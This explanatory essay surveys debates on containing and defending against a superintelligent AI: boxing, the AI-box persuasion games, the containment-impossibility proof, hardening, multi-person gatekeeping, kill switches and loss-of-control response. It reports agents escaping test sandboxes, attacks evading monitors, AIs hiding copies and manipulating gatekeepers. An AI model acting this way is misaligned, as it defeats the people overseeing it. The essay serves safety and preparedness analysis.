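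Buterin expects defenders to do better still in cybersecurity. Developers could run the best bug-finding AI on their software before releasing it, so an attacker with similar tools would find few bugs left. He says that if 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI could not write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes. Against manipulation, he wants people to have AI assistants that run on their own devices and work only for them. An app in Taiwan already checks messages for rumours and suspicious links. He thinks that in an emergency it might be enough for politicians, officials and a few programmers to have such assistants.

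But a superintelligence that can write secure code may not do so. The alignment researcher Abram Demski points out that the scenario's best AIs all belong to one coalition. If a defence could block their takeover, they could fail to invent it or supply a poor version. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, suggests that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences, ask human experts for theirs, and become suspicious if the AI had missed a great idea. Kokotajlo doubts that this would work, because employees would disagree about whether the AI had hidden the idea or had simply judged it less promising. The comparison would also miss any defence that the human experts hadn't thought of.

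Buterin says his defences can succeed only if a hostile AI does not control all local security forces, cannot disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and does not control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. Kokotajlo adds that surviving the first attack would not be enough. Even if France kept its power grid running, he says, it would still have to defeat an army of robots built in the factories of the United States and China.

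### Three reasons why defence may fall short

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by a team at MIRI, calls defensive technology and resilience "noble aims" but insufficient. The team think some technologies will be offence-dominant, meaning that attacking takes far fewer resources than defending. Even defences that eventually win may arrive late, and superintelligence may bring entirely new kinds of weapon. Buterin agrees that defence is unrealistic when one side gets very far ahead of everyone else. His case for defence therefore assumes a world with many AIs of similar strength, and MIRI's objections matter most if they hold there too.

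Offence-dominant technologies would be dangerous in such a world. Scher and colleagues suggest biological weapons as a possible example. If an attack costs $1 million and a full defence costs $1 billion, a rich country can afford to defend itself against a terrorist group, because it has far more than a thousand times the group's resources, but not against an equally rich rival. Each additional AI with access to the weapon also adds a potential attacker. The danger shrinks if most of the AIs are on people's side and can find the attackers first. Kokotajlo compares this to murder, which societies deal with by catching murderers rather than by giving everyone body armour. Buterin would rather protect everyone, since an AI could take over a central surveillance system and turn it against people.

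Late defenses are less dangerous when attackers and defenders have equally capable AIs. The defenders' AIs would find most flaws at about the same time as the attackers' AIs, so society would be exposed only while people installed the fixes. Whether it could survive that period depends on what the attackers could do during it. Kokotajlo thinks that defenders six months behind would probably lose. Davidson disagrees, because building physical infrastructure and carrying out a takeover would both take years, so a six-month delay would matter less. His argument holds for an attacker that needs an army of robots, but an attack with a virus wouldn't require years of building.

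A six-month lead also gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. Buterin explained to 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same, but if growth itself speeds up, the ratio widens. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold each year, which would give a leader six months ahead about three times as much as its nearest rival. If AI research sped up until growth was a thousandfold each year, the same lead would give it about 32 times as much. Buterin's worst case is a sudden discovery, such as a way to increase computing power a hundredfold, because the first to find it could use it at once and then make all the later discoveries before anyone else. One AI could therefore move far ahead of others that were once similar to it, and defences that kept pace at first would begin to fall behind.

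Yudkowsky doubts that defenders would keep pace even if AI progressed slowly. He has asked people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Such an AI was presumably no harder to build than the chatbots that caused the harm. Defenders with tools as good as the attackers' can still be late because nobody has asked them to start.

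The risk from new weapons is the hardest to assess. Scher and colleagues consider it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against. If AI made 20 powerful technologies possible, and each had an independent 5% chance of fitting that description, the chance that at least one would fit it is 64%. With a 1% chance each, it would be only 18%. Nobody knows the real numbers, so Scher and colleagues are more confident than their argument allows. They are right, though, that defenders have to succeed every time. Generous and colleagues add that AI makes searching very cheap. It can generate and test a thousand new algorithms for a code-breaking problem in a few minutes, for a few hundred dollars.

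Several AIs of similar strength would probably discover the same new weapon within months of each other. Defenders would then at least understand what they faced, unless the first attack had already decided the outcome. If one AI were far ahead, people might not recognise the weapon until the AI used it.

Having AIs of similar strength would not protect people if all of them were misaligned. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in Kokotajlo's discussion, expects they would cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson replies that a single AI could benefit from reporting the others, since people can make binding offers through courts and contracts, while AIs plotting a coup would have little reason to trust each other. But people can enforce a contract only while they control the courts, and an AI strong enough to win could break its promise afterwards.

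Buterin's plan therefore needs at least one strong AI that people can trust. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that, leaving the most careful company too far behind to defend anyone. Buterin wants to slow AI development down. He thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and less dangerous still in 30, because people would have longer to build their defences.

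## Confining a superintelligence and hardening its targets

Technical preparation is meant to stop an attack from succeeding, whereas resilience helps a society absorb the damage. Developers can confine an AI where it runs, and the owners of power grids, laboratories and weapons can harden them against an AI that has escaped or was never confined.

Confinement protects everything at once, because an AI that can't get out can't attack anything outside. But it works only if whoever runs the AI chooses to confine it, and a thief who stole the model might not. Hardening protects a target no matter who built the AI, and it also works against people who use an obedient AI to seize power. But defenders have to secure every target that matters, and many of these belong to organisations that have never thought about superintelligence.

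### Ways to confine an AI

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished methods that limit what an AI can do from methods that shape its goals. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises four methods of the first kind. Boxing restricts the AI's connections to the outside world. Stunting gives it slow hardware or poor data. Tripwires shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. Incentives make it depend on rewards that people control, but this method is fragile because the AI may not trust people to deliver the rewards.

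Confining an AI forces developers to choose between safety and usefulness. They could put the computer in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and let nothing out, but then they would gain nothing from building the AI. The philosopher David Chalmers called a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which quotes him, reports that researchers generally agree that nobody could maintain confinement.

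A compromise is to let the AI answer only yes or no. This makes it much harder for the AI to persuade people, but 20 such answers can still convey any of 1,048,576 messages. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that even narrow channels would be enough for an AI to escape. In 1993 he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. The prisoners would have 114 years to think during each hour that passed for their masters. Vinge argued that over the years they could surely find some "helpful advice" that would also set them free.

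A completely sealed box has a different problem, because people would discover any holes too late to repair them. In the discussion of *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a reader asks how anyone would know the box had worked if no information came out. The planner replies that people would soon notice any holes, because the superintelligence would change the world dramatically and probably make the Earth uninhabitable.

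Companies also have commercial reasons to give AI access to the outside world, since customers pay for agents that can search the web, run programs and act on their behalf. In 2026, AI agents that were far from superintelligent escaped test environments meant to isolate them and broke into outside organisations. The companies say they traced these attacks to their agents only after the attacks were over. These escapes are evidence about confinement built under commercial pressure, and a more careful developer could do better. But a developer who learns of an escape days or weeks later could not rely on stopping a superintelligence in time.

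### The AI-box experiments

Even a box without technical flaws has a weak point if a person can open it. Yudkowsky used to argue with people who couldn't imagine any words that would make them release an AI. In 2002 he proposed a game in which he would play the AI and one of them would guard the box.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the rules. The two players talk by text for two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily types that the AI is out, and otherwise the gatekeeper wins. The AI player may make threats or promises within the story but may not offer real bribes, and the gatekeeper has to keep talking until time is up. Neither player may reveal afterwards what they said.

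Yudkowsky won the first two games, for stakes of $10 and $20. People then offered him thousands of dollars, and he played three more. He won the first of these, lost the other two and stopped, because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. The only hint he has given about his method is that there was no clever trick and he "just did it the hard way".

Others have since played with mixed results. The gatekeeper who wrote the summary of the rules lost. A player called Tuxedage, who tried both roles, reports two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* and thinks winning as the AI is much easier than most people assume. The AI player in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

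Three AI wins in five games are weak evidence of how often gatekeepers fail. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, rather than volunteers who had heard of the game and wanted to play it, the 95% confidence interval for the AI player's chance of winning would run from about 15% to 95%. Because nobody published the conversations, outsiders can't tell whether the winning arguments would work on a trained guard.

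The games do refute one claim people had made, that no words could persuade a determined person to open the box, because a single loss by such a person disproves it. Yudkowsky won with only human intelligence, in two hours, against people who had bet money that he would fail.

But the rules also made the gatekeeper's job harder than it needs to be. One reader of the frustrated player's account would decide in advance to give every offer the same refusal, and expects to be bored for two hours. Another would tell a real AI that its argument sounded plausible, then sleep on it and ask other smart people what they thought. The game doesn't allow that kind of delay and consultation, but a laboratory could require it. The gatekeepers also knew that nothing would really escape, which may have made some of them more willing to give in. So the experiments are a good argument against relying on one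 person with the power to open the box, but a weak one against better arrangements.

### The proof that perfect containment is impossible

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no safeguards could make confinement completely reliable. They imagine an ideal control system that lets an AI act only when its actions would not harm people. The system would have to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, and they use a famous result in computer science to show that no method can always do so.

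The result concerns the halting problem. Some programs finish, while others run forever, for example because they repeat the same steps in a loop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no checker can always be right.

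The containment proof turns a perfect harm-checker into a perfect halting-checker:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program *R* on the input *D* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* without affecting the outside world and then does something that harms people.
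3. HaltHarm reaches its second step only if *T* finishes. It therefore harms people if *T* finishes and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether *T* finishes on *I*.
5. Because *T* and *I* could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program a computer can run, and that it has at least one way to harm people. It could then run HaltHarm with any *T* and *I*, so predicting its behaviour in every case would require the impossible procedure.

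The proof is valid, and it shows that no single procedure can correctly sort every possible program into harmful and harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers accept approximate answers to other problems of this kind, and say that the best case for containment would be an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero.

A small error rate could still be dangerous if the checker had to make many decisions. If each check independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in a million checks is about 63%.

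### Whether the proof applies to a particular AI

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a University of Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, objects that developers need to judge only the program they have built, not every possible program. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable, and engineers have used formal verification (mathematical proof about what a program does) to show that an entire operating system works as designed.

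CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. A person with a pencil and enough paper could in principle carry out any computation, yet people choose which ones to do for reasons that others can often understand. Developers could build an AI that never runs arbitrary programs, and it might still outperform people at every task people care about.

Alfonseca and colleagues answer that verification works only for narrow programs with limited inputs, such as those that schedule trains. They think an AI that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would have to take in information about the whole world and be free to compute whatever it needed.

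An example from Alfonseca and colleagues shows how both sides can be right. A busy beaver is a very simple kind of program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, nobody knew whether the best five-state candidate, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was a busy beaver, because people had not managed to analyze about 40 other machines. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that it was. This solved one case of a problem that has no general solution, as CSER would expect. But a five-state machine is tiny compared with an AI model, which has billions of parameters, and even for six states the record when the paper appeared was already more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

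A simpler reason why the proof doesn't make containment hopeless is that Alfonseca and colleagues require a control system that never allows a harmful action and never blocks a harmless one. A developer could instead block every action that they can't show to be harmless. This would also stop many useful actions, and in the extreme case it would amount to leaving the AI switched off, but no theorem forbids it. The question is therefore how much useful work developers could approve this way.

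At present, formal verification can probably do little to show that an AI is safe. CSER recommends writing programs so that people can analyse them, but developers don't write a modern AI model line by line, and today's agents routinely write and run new programs. Engineers who verify an operating system also work from an exact description of what it should do, but nobody has such a description of "does not harm people", or a mathematical model of the world in which to test it. CSER agrees that an AI could be too complex to predict in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

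The proof applies equally to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people run billions of programs on connected computers without any formal guarantee that one of them won't start a nuclear war. Undecidability therefore can't explain why a superintelligence would be more dangerous than a phone app. The danger comes from its abilities and goals, which the proof doesn't address. Even *On Controllability of AI*, a paper skeptical of confinement, describes the result as holding only for arbitrary programs.

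### Hardening as security engineering

In a 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater instead ask what could protect the things an AI might attack. They hypothesise that practical safeguards against a superintelligence are feasible. They treat the AI as an attacker that is extraordinarily capable but still subject to mathematical and physical limits. They don't expect a perfect defence, but they hope to deny some attacks, delay others and expose the attacker.

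They divide the problem into four parts that security engineers already use:

- Primitives are the basic building blocks, which rest on mathematics or physics. A truly random key is an example.
- Protocols are rules for combining the building blocks, such as who holds a key and when they may use it.
- Practices keep the protocols usable by real people, who forget passwords and take shortcuts.
- Threat models describe exactly what the attacker can do.

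Threat modeling is the hardest part of defending against a superintelligence, because people who expect it to win decline to say how. Vermeer and Heitzenrater address this by imagining an attacker whose abilities grow in stages and asking what defenders could add at each stage.

In their example, Alice and Bob want to exchange a message, and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. At first AIvan can find keys stored on their computers, and by the end it can invent new physics. Alice and Bob add four layers of defence. The last column of the table gives some of what each layer would still depend on.

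| Layer | What it denies AIvan | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Keys kept offline | Keys it could find on a connected computer | Everyone who can physically reach the keys |
| Faraday shielding | Signals that the equipment gives off | Shielding without gaps, even while people go in and out |
| Post-quantum encryption | Decryption with a quantum computer | Some mathematical problems remaining hard |
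| A one-time pad, which is a truly random key as long as the message | Any way to work out the message from the encrypted text | Safe delivery of the key, which Alice and Bob must use only once |

The third layer is weaker than it looks because nobody has proved that the problems behind post-quantum encryption are hard. Cryptographers trust them because many clever people have failed to solve them, but a superintelligence might succeed.

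The fourth layer doesn't have this weakness because it uses a one-time pad, which no amount of computing power can break. But one-time pads failed in an unexpected way during the Second World War, as the planner of the sealed cryptographic box acknowledges. The mathematics was sound then too, so the failure must have come from how people used the pads.

AIvan has to get past each layer in turn, which takes time, computing power or energy, and each attempt gives Alice and Bob another chance to notice it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call this practical security. Locks and safes work the same way, since a safe is sold on how long it would delay a burglar rather than on a promise that nobody could open it.

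The example is also unusually easy. Alice and Bob only need to keep a message secret, and they can decide not to send it if they are in doubt. The operators of a power station have to keep it running, obey genuine instructions quickly and reject false ones. A one-time pad would hide their instructions from an AI but would not stop it from cutting the cable or damaging a turbine. Mathematical limits protect secrets better than they protect machines, and an AI would need to control or disable many machines to take over the world.

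### Persuasion and the number of gatekeepers

An AI that couldn't break a code could try to persuade someone to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as a side channel, the security term for a route around a protocol. Because persuasion can fail and expose the AI, they recommend rules that require people to act together, such as having more than one person authorise an action or splitting a secret key among several people.

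Suppose an AI has to persuade five gatekeepers, each of whom gives in half the time, and suppose their decisions are independent. The AI gets past all five with a probability of

0.5⁵ = 1/32,

or about 3%. Five people who are individually no more reliable than a coin toss would stop 97% of attempts.

But the AI may be able to try again. If nobody notices its failures and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

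1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96.

The same five gatekeepers would therefore stop almost any one attempt, but an AI that kept trying would almost always get past them. With ten gatekeepers, its chance of succeeding in 100 attempts would fall to about 9%, but it would still be likely to succeed if it could make thousands.

Detection changes the result much more. The next table assumes that defenders have a certain chance of noticing each failed attempt, and that they stop the AI for good once they notice one.

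| Chance of noticing a failed attempt | Chance that the AI succeeds within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96% |
| 1% | 75% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 100% | 3% |

If the gatekeepers report even half of the failed attempts, the AI's chance of success falls from 96% to 6%. A laboratory might reach that reporting rate by training its staff to report every strange request, including those they refused. An AI that understood the odds might not try, or might wait for a better opportunity.

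The second assumption, that the gatekeepers decide independently, is easier for an intelligent attacker to break. Five people with the same employer and training may find the same argument convincing. They may also obey the same manager, in which case the AI needs to deceive only one person. If there were a 10% chance that the AI had found something that worked on all five, and their decisions were otherwise independent, its chance of success on the first attempt would be about 13% instead of 3%. Adding more gatekeepers of the same kind could not bring it below 10%.

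The same difficulty affects Bostrom's suggestion to build several AIs that only answer questions, each with slightly different code, and to show people an answer only if all of them agree. This would catch a lie told by just one AI, but it would be much less useful if similar training had given them all the same hidden goal.

If a split key needs all five people's parts, one person who is ill or refuses to come to work can lock everyone out. Organisations therefore often let any three of the five unlock the system. Under this rule, if each gatekeeper gives in half the time, an AI would have a 50% chance of success per attempt, the same as with one gatekeeper. If each gives in 10% of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.9%. So the rule helps only if the gatekeepers are reliable, and nobody knows how reliable people would be against a superintelligence.

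In *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a friend of the writer argues that people, unlike software, notice strange events, adapt to new tricks and push back. The writer answers that historical figures have gained enormous power through other people, and that an AI could do the same by choosing a range of human allies and helping them take over a country.

The friend's point is strong where defenders decide who has access, because a small group of guards can learn from each failed attempt and warn one another. The writer's point is strong where the AI can choose whom to approach. If any one of 1,000 people could open a door alone, and each had an independent 1% chance of giving in, the AI would almost certainly find someone who would. Governments and companies could therefore improve their odds by cutting the number of people with individual access to weapons, dangerous germs and the controls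 of vital services. Requiring several people to agree before anyone can act also makes a system safer.

### Objections to hardening

The RAND paper also suggests that many existing safeguards against people might keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI. Critics find this clearly wrong, because people have already got past many of these safeguards. The computer worm Stuxnet, for instance, reached machines in an Iranian nuclear plant that were not connected to the internet. If a defence fails against human spies and criminals, there is no reason to expect it to hold against something much more capable.

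This is a fair objection to relying on present security, but better safeguards may still be possible. The objection also suggests an inexpensive first test, in which human experts attack a safeguard before anyone relies on it against an AI, and designers repair or discard it if the experts defeat it. Passing would not prove much, since the attackers would be only human.

The next objection is that hardening takes too long. Engineers have to assess each safeguard, correct it and assess it again as attackers improve, which could take years even for one industry. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* similarly concludes from the organisation's own research that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives. In a fast takeoff, defenders would have only the safeguards they had already designed for weaker attackers.

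Defenders would also have many targets to protect. Critics imagine an AI that kills 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, to frighten the rest into submission. It might do this with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, by poisoning food or water, by damaging nuclear power stations or by taking control of large numbers of self-driving cars. Surrounding all of these targets with layers of reliable gatekeepers would be an immense project, and most of their owners don't yet believe they need it.

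Some targets are more urgent than others, though. An AI would have to seize a huge number of cars to kill as many people as it could with one suitable virus or a few hundred nuclear warheads. Defenders could start with the places where a single failure would be catastrophic, which are far fewer than all the places an AI might attack. Securing them would leave the AI with slower and more visible methods, but it would not help against a weapon based on science that people hadn't discovered, because nobody would know which targets to protect.

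Vermeer and Heitzenrater present their idea as a hypothesis that still needs formalising and testing, so their paper is not evidence that a superintelligence could be stopped. Critics accept that the approach might work against some kinds of attacker. They also value that it doesn't depend on where the AI came from, so it would apply even to one that a reckless group had trained or stolen. They would be considerably more hopeful if governments began measuring how well AI systems can manipulate people, and increased the number of people an AI would have to persuade before it could reach a dangerous weapon. These steps require no new invention and would also hinder human thieves and terrorists.

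## Responding after control is lost

If an AI escapes and reaches targets that nobody has hardened, people can still try to shut it down. This would be harder than switching off one computer, because large AI systems already run on many machines in several data centres, and an escaped AI could copy itself to machines its developers don't own.

Companies are building partial switches instead. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A second AI now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But of 40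 specially designed attacks, 20 escaped Anthropic's monitoring in all ten trials, and it caught only eight every time.

### Gruetzemacher's framework

Most work on AI safety is about keeping control of AI, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) is about how to respond after losing it. It starts from Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, under which regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". In the first case, people need a plan to contain the AI, neutralise it and recover. No response can help in the second, so the only useful work is what people do beforehand to prevent it.

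Gruetzemacher then separates accidents from attacks. In an accidental loss of control, AI agents might compete for electricity or money faster than anyone could intervene, without any of them intending harm. Disconnecting them from each other would end the problem. He therefore recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. The breakers should be easy to reset, and if one fails, the system should be disconnected automatically. Governments could introduce them now without losing much political support.

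In an adversarial loss of control, an AI deliberately works against people and adapts to what they do. Gruetzemacher recommends responding with a ladder of increasingly severe measures, an idea he borrows from nuclear strategy. Each measure stays in place until people have verified that the threat is gone.

He also counts it as an accident if people gradually come to depend on AI so much that they can no longer switch it off. Circuit breakers seem badly suited to this case, because nothing happens suddenly enough to trip them, and tripping them would stop the services people depend on.

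The severity of the response has three classes.

| Class | Against an adversarial AI | Against an accident | Scale of disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, points where a person must approve | One data centre at most |
| 1 | Shutdown of many data centres, network cuts, disabling of robots | Emergency shutdown orders, splitting of national networks | Serious restrictions on vital infrastructure |
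| 2 | Shutdown of power and factories | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Probably catastrophic in itself |

Gruetzemacher proposes that leaders choose a class of response when the incident threatens about as much damage as that response would cause. A Class 2 shutdown could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, so he would reserve it for incidents that threaten humanity's control of its future.

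### An escape, step by step

Suppose a company discovers that one of its models has copied itself to rented servers in a dozen countries. The model is very capable, but it has not yet built up backups and still depends on computers that people can identify. Gruetzemacher thinks this period would be short.

The company isolates its own data centre, a Class 0 measure that does not affect copies elsewhere. Governments then take Class 1 measures: shutting down the rented servers, cutting network links and disabling robots the AI might use. These work only if the AI depends on machines that the authorities can find and control. If it has already spread to home computers, the remaining step is to cut the power.

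The response could fail before it begins, because someone must first notice the escape and recognise it. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming, manipulation and deception. But *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

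A series of exercises at RAND shows how a government might lose that time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same fictional crisis, in which officials, former officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers. A cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had launched the attack, and to get China's help locking down networks if a rogue AI had, but they could hardly do both.

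The players learned the answer a week later in the game, when AI agents had already spread around the world and begun to take over factories. They doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown, and they didn't know what else a shutdown would damage. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephones and networks they needed to organise a response.

The exercises show which decisions experienced people couldn't make with the information and tools they had. The players also found some measures they would take no matter who was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres, and officials could prepare those in advance. The exercises can't show how a real AI would behave, because the organisers wrote the plot.

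Even if containment succeeds, the AI may still exist. Gruetzemacher warns that it could have hidden copies of itself that restart when people reconnect the network, having learned from the failed attempt. If there were 1,000 hidden copies and investigators had a 99.9% chance of finding each one, they would still have about a 63% chance of missing at least one. It would also be hard to tell whether the AI was hiding or gone, while the pressure to restore services would grow every day.

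Governments could keep some restrictions in place indefinitely, for example by restoring power but leaving networks off. They could also replace all the computing and network equipment. Gruetzemacher thinks replacement would give nearly complete confidence but doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage was already close to existential.

Recovery would mean restoring government, finance, digital services and supply chains while repairing the damage from both the AI and the shutdown. Gruetzemacher would restart data centres in a restricted "safe mode" and keep them in it until people had checked them. He adds that even a quick recovery would be inadequate if it concentrated power or left people unable to change course later. A government that had taken control of every network in an emergency might be reluctant to give it up.

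### RAND's evaluation of last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do if a rogue AI had already spread around the world. Vermeer, who also led RAND's extinction study, told Vox that people propose "wild options" without asking whether they would work (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026). He chose three options that could have a global effect and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice.

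The most destructive is an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon detonated high in the atmosphere or in space produces a burst of energy that can damage electronics on the ground. But the pulse is strong only over an area of about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the Earth's land, or 15 million square kilometres, the United States would need about

15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150

detonations. The buildings that house data centres would weaken the pulse, and nobody can know how much equipment it would destroy without trying it. It might also do more harm to people than to the AI, because it could cripple the power grids and communications that people would need to keep fighting. Other nuclear powers would probably take it for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, and that cutting power locally would be better wherever people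 know what to target.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very difficult, because its designers gave it few central points of failure. Governments could disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of the address list would keep most of the system working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Governments could also try to cut the physical links, which include more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect to one another, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, satellites and private connections. A handful of the exchange points carry a disproportionate share of international traffic. Disabling the busiest would slow an AI down without isolating it completely,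 and people would have to hunt for it without the internet.

The third option is to send other AI programs after the rogue. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue and delete it. To win, it might need as much freedom as the rogue, and people could then lose control of it too. But people could give the hunter/killer whole data centres, while the rogue might have to find computing power on scattered devices. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has built them.

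He concludes that existing tools may not stop an AI that has spread worldwide, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that the lack of good tools makes prevention extremely important.

Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with the last of these. But Vermeer's results are mainly evidence against an improvised response by one country. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, and he expects coordinated preparation to make more options available. Gruetzemacher's plan relies on those measures, so Vermeer's evaluation neither confirms nor refutes it.

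### From "impossible" to "extremely costly"

Gruetzemacher's central claim is that preparation can, in some cases, make regaining control "extremely costly" rather than "impossible". Experts would list the conditions people need to regain control, and engineers would make those conditions as hard to break as possible. He builds on Vermeer and Heitzenrater's idea that safeguards can rest on physical and mathematical limits.

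In the first example, every autonomous robot would need a fresh cryptographic code at regular intervals from a system under human control, and its hardware would stop it without one. An AI that seized a million robots could use them only until their codes expired. It would then need to obtain new codes or build robots without the restriction. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed something similar for AI chips in 2024. According to Axios, versions of this technology exist, but the think tank says they need much better protection against tampering. Countries would also have to agree to put the technology in all advanced chips.

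In the other example, people would be able to quickly shut down every large power plant and grid by physical means, such as a switch that no computer can override. Two people would have to be present to authorise a restart. An AI could not prevent this shutdown by hacking alone, though it could still deceive the operators or attack them with robots.

These conditions would be most useful together, since an AI that lost both robots and power could not run factories for long. But solar panels and small generators would keep working after the large plants stopped, and a country might refuse to fit the robot controls, or criminals might remove them. If the codes travelled over the internet, a network shutdown would also stop robots delivering food, unless people could renew the codes by hand.

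A larger problem is that Gruetzemacher assumes for these examples that systems that are secure today would stay secure against a superintelligence, which is the point in dispute. He also wants the list of conditions to be exhaustive, but nobody can list all the conditions for surviving a technology that humans haven't discovered. He has shown how preparation could make some attacks reversible, but he hasn't shown that it could make all of them reversible.

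Preparation would be worth having even if it left some attacks hopeless. In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, 90% of attacks were hopeless and a good response could stop half of the rest, so *g* was 0.95 and the risk of extinction was 0.38. If preparation lowered the hopeless share to 70%, and a good response could still stop half of the rest, *g* would fall to 0.85 and the risk to 0.34. Prevention would have to lower *c* from 0.4 to about 0.36 to reduce the risk as much.

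People can also limit in advance what an AI could seize. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, an Apollo Research report by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), recommends giving each AI system only the access and permissions its task requires. They expect society eventually to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. Solving alignment would not remove this danger, because an AI with good goals could still malfunction. According to Gruetzemacher, a framework from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience also treats an AI's power as a condition for loss of control, along with misalignment and resistance to correction. Governments can limit that power even when they can't tell what the AI's goals are.

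### Food, medicine and the decision to shut down

If cutting the power to stop an AI would leave a country without food and medicine, its leaders will hesitate, and they may wait for certainty until it is too late to act. Gruetzemacher therefore wants countries to prepare for the harm a shutdown would do, so that leaders are more willing to order one when it is needed.

A simple calculation shows how much reserves could matter. Suppose that, without a shutdown, there is a probability *p* that the AI will kill all *N* people on Earth. A shutdown would cost *S* lives and would stop the AI with probability *q*. Counting only deaths, the shutdown saves lives on average if

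*p* > *S* / (*qN* + (1 − *q*)*S*).

If *N* is 8 billion and *q* is one half, leaders should order a shutdown that would kill a billion people only if they think the chance of extinction is above about 22%. If reserves reduced the toll to 100 million, that threshold would fall to about 2.5%. Early evidence of a rogue AI will probably be weak, so a country with good reserves could act days or weeks before a country without them.

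Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their findings. He also wants more secure supplies of medicines and more backup power, and he notes that cold countries would be especially vulnerable to a loss of natural gas in winter. The players in RAND's exercises wanted backup systems for food, health care and finance.

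These reserves would have to work without the services the government was shutting down. A warehouse full of grain is much less useful if the only record of its contents is online, or if the lorries can't get fuel. Household supplies might last a few weeks, but neutralising the AI could take much longer.

### Whether readiness would deter an AI

One objection to relying on shutdown is that a capable AI would behave well while people controlled its power supply. It would act against them only once it had its own factories, hidden copies and human allies, and a shutdown could no longer stop it. So people would never have a reason to shut it down in time.

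Gruetzemacher replies that readiness makes a takeover harder to plan. An AI could not be sure that it had found every switch, or that leaders would hesitate to use them, and this uncertainty might deter it. Reserves also help make the threat of a shutdown credible, because without them a shutdown would starve the country, and an AI that knew this could reasonably expect leaders not to order one.

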